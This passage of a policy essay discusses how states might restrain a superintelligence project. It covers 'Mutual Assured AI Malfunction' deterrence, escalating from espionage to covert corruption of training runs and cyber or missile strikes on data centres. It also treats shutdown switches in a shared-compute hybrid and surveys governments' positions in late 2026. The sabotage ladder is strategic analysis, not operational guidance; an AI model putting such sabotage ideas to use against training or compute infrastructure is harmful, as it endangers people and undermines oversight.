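States that can't agree on a project or a limit might still stop each other by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No great power, they argue, would sit still while a rival gained the means to dominate it. A confrontation would go roughly like this:

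1. Each state spies on the others' AI projects.
2. If one project seems close to a decisive lead, a rival warns its government to stop.
3. If the warning fails, the rival sabotages the project covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run.
4. If that fails too, it attacks the data centres or their power stations, at first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles.

The hope is that the warning will be enough, because a state that knows its project would be disabled has little reason to seek dominance. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter account of the same idea, describes a nation on the brink of superintelligence as a "national security emergency" for its rivals.

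Deterrence needs no treaty or trust, and it gives outsiders a power that good standing doesn't. Its main weakness is that it lacks a trigger as clear as a missile launch, because no single event marks the moment when AI research starts to accelerate out of control. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR's evaluators could only place the company's pace of research within a wide range. A foreign spy would know less and might have only weeks to decide.

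A consortium would also be harder to disable than one national project. If a cyberattack had a 70% chance of stopping any one data centre, independent of the others, it would have only a 4% chance of stopping all nine in nine countries. An attack on the Dutch or German site might also draw all of NATO into the conflict. Forethought recommends spreading out the computers to restrain the US, but this would also weaken the threat of attack that restrains the consortium.

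This makes reassurance more valuable. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that the project will come to dominate it. Sabotage would halve that chance but carry a 10% risk of a war that the rival considers equally bad. The 15-point reduction outweighs the 10% risk of war, so the rival attacks. If inspections and auditors had already lowered the rival's estimate to 15%, sabotage would reduce it by only 7.5 points, and the rival would hold back. Deterrence and good standing can therefore support each other, provided good standing offers real evidence and not only money.

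#### Deterrence with shared computers

One hybrid would turn the threat into a formal right. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities and coordinate safe development there. It could cut off anyone who misused the computers. Each participating state would also keep means of halting dangerous work, from collective shutdown switches to unilateral intervention in an extreme case. France, Britain or the EU could start with an open coalition and announce what would make them intervene.

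This would restore some of the outside checks that a consortium loses when former rivals join it. If the organisation tried to rule, its members could still disable it. Concentrating the chips would also make them easier to inspect than if they were scattered across thousands of data centres.

But the hybrid lets many governments stop the machines. If each of 30 states had a 2% chance a year of wrongly stopping them on its own, the chance of at least one wrongful stop would be 45% a year. The switches could require several states to agree, like the founders' switches in the last section, but a right to unilateral intervention has no such safeguard. An organisation that controlled most of the world's frontier computing would also have a far wider mandate than a joint laboratory, because it would have to find and shut down computing outside its facilities, including in countries that never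 joined. It therefore belongs closer to the world-government end of the scale.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has publicly asked for a joint superintelligence project with a limited mandate. Most of what they have asked for is oversight:

| Initiative | Oversight | Restraint | Joint development |
|---|---|---|---|
| September statement by 21 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory tests and perhaps a new international body | States would meet when AI crosses agreed thresholds | No |
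| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Independent safety checks and incident reports | People must be able to intervene | No |
| US-led Kyoto Vision | No | No | No, only wider access to AI for scientists |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange of testing methods and incident alerts | On military use only | No |
| China's proposed organisation | Common rules and standards | No | No |

The September statement came out on 22 September, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) counts 22 countries instead of 21. The US and China, the leading AI powers, didn't sign, and neither did the UK, France, Japan or India.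 The statement's proposal to convene states at agreed thresholds comes closest to what a consortium needs, because states could negotiate one at such a meeting.

In October the US and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists Germany, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and the UK among them. The signatories promised researchers more access to AI tools, data and computers, but they did not agree to build a superintelligence together.

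All nine founding countries in Forethought's draft backed at least one of the two documents. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed the call for oversight; the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand endorsed the American declaration; and Germany did both. A coalition of the eight countries other than the US would therefore have to bring together governments that have asked for international control and some that have so far preferred to stay close to Washington. Germany is the obvious country to convene them.

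Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the planned Manchester Compact. The Greek news site Enikos, citing Politico, expects difficulties from American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

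The American reservations are strong. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, and Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A consortium might have a slightly better chance than a regulator, because the US would own most of it and run it day to day. An administration that dislikes foreign rules could present it as an American project with paying partners, but it might still object to the clauses that make the project safe for those partners, because they are foreign rules too.

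RAND, an American research institute that advises the government, includes a US-led consortium with China among seven strategies for the transition to superintelligence. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises RAND's advice in *Import AI 473*. The consortium would have pooled computing, shared governance and verification, while the other strategies range from American dominance to a worldwide moratorium. RAND advises keeping several strategies open because nobody knows how the transition will go. The choice depends on factors such as how close the danger is, whether states can restrain themselves, and whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage.

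Much of what RAND wants the US to pay for now, including tools to verify agreements and better information about who has which computers, would also be useful to a consortium. Clark thinks the US is in practice following the acceleration strategy, which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe.

Washington can keep its options open for only so long, because some of them expire. The allies can offer the US chips only while it still needs them, and China is more likely to accept a common limit while it isn't sure it will lose the race. If Washington waits until it knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming, a consortium may no longer be possible.
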